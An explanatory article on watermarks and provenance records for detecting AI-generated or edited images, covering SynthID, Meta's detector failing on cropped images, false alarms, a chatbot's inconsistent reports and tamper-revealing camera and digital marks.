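A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the pixels. In July 2026, SynthID helped expose a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital. The mark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. OpenAI has added SynthID to its images since May 2026, alongside a provenance record, so one can remain if the other is lost.

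Other marks are less durable. When Meta launched its image generator Muse Image, it also previewed a tool that looks for a watermark called Content Seal. Vyas and Davis (2026) tested the tool for Reuters on 40 images from the generator, in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*. It recognised all the originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to about a third to a half of their original size. With so few images, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. People crop pictures every day, so the test measured robustness to ordinary editing, and a forger who deliberately attacked the mark might evade the tool more often.

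False alarms should be rare with a well-designed watermark. If an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching each bit of a 40-bit mark, it matches all of them about once in a trillion times. Yet Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. Five cases do not give an error rate, and someone could have used an AI tool on a picture without the politician knowing. But users see only the detector's final answer, so an error anywhere in the service is as harmful as a weak watermark.

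Some errors seem to come from the chatbot that reports the result. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of an arrested activist that the White House had doctored to show her crying. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, and in a third test said that Google's AI had not made it. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes Gemini contradicting its earlier result for a video file and apparently confusing results within one chat. An analyst who uses such a tool should repeat the check in a new chat, though direct access to the watermark detector would be better.

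### Marks that break when someone edits

A mark can instead be designed to break wherever someone changes the picture. *NOWA* (Vargas, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) puts such a mark into a camera's optics. A thin patterned plate in the aperture, called a phase mask, blurs the light in a known way, so some components of the scene never reach the sensor. A neural network then produces a sharp picture and fills in the missing components according to a learned rule.

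Suppose a camera's optics recorded only the average of two neighbouring pixels. The pairs 12, 12 and 10, 14 would then produce the same reading. If the network that reconstructs the image always turned an average of 12 into 10, 14, a pasted pair of 11, 13 would have the right average but the wrong difference. In the real system, the components that the sensor cannot record are more complicated, and another network checks them and marks regions that look wrong. Vargas and colleagues report that in simulations the system locates edits about as well as leading digital watermarks. They also built a prototype camera.

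NOWA's protection depends on keeping its optical design and network secret. Vargas and colleagues argue that a stolen network would not be enough without the optics. But a forger who had both could in principle simulate the blur in software and run the network on an edited picture. NOWA then has the same weakness as any system that keeps a secret inside a device many people own.

*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals in one digital watermark. One survives common processing and identifies the source, while the other breaks locally and shows where someone edited the picture. If nobody has changed the file, the software can remove both signals and restore the original exactly. Chen and colleagues criticise ordinary detectors because, without a key, they cannot tell harmless edits from malicious ones. A key solves only part of that problem, because it can show that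 a region changed after marking but not why.

Marks do not remove the need for other evidence, because most pictures still have none. A missing mark is weak evidence of forgery unless nearly all genuine pictures carry one. If 20% of genuine photographs had a signed record and no forgeries did, a missing record would multiply the odds of forgery by only 1.25. If 99% had one, it would multiply them by 100. Even then, someone could display a forged picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature would be valid, because the camera did take that photograph.
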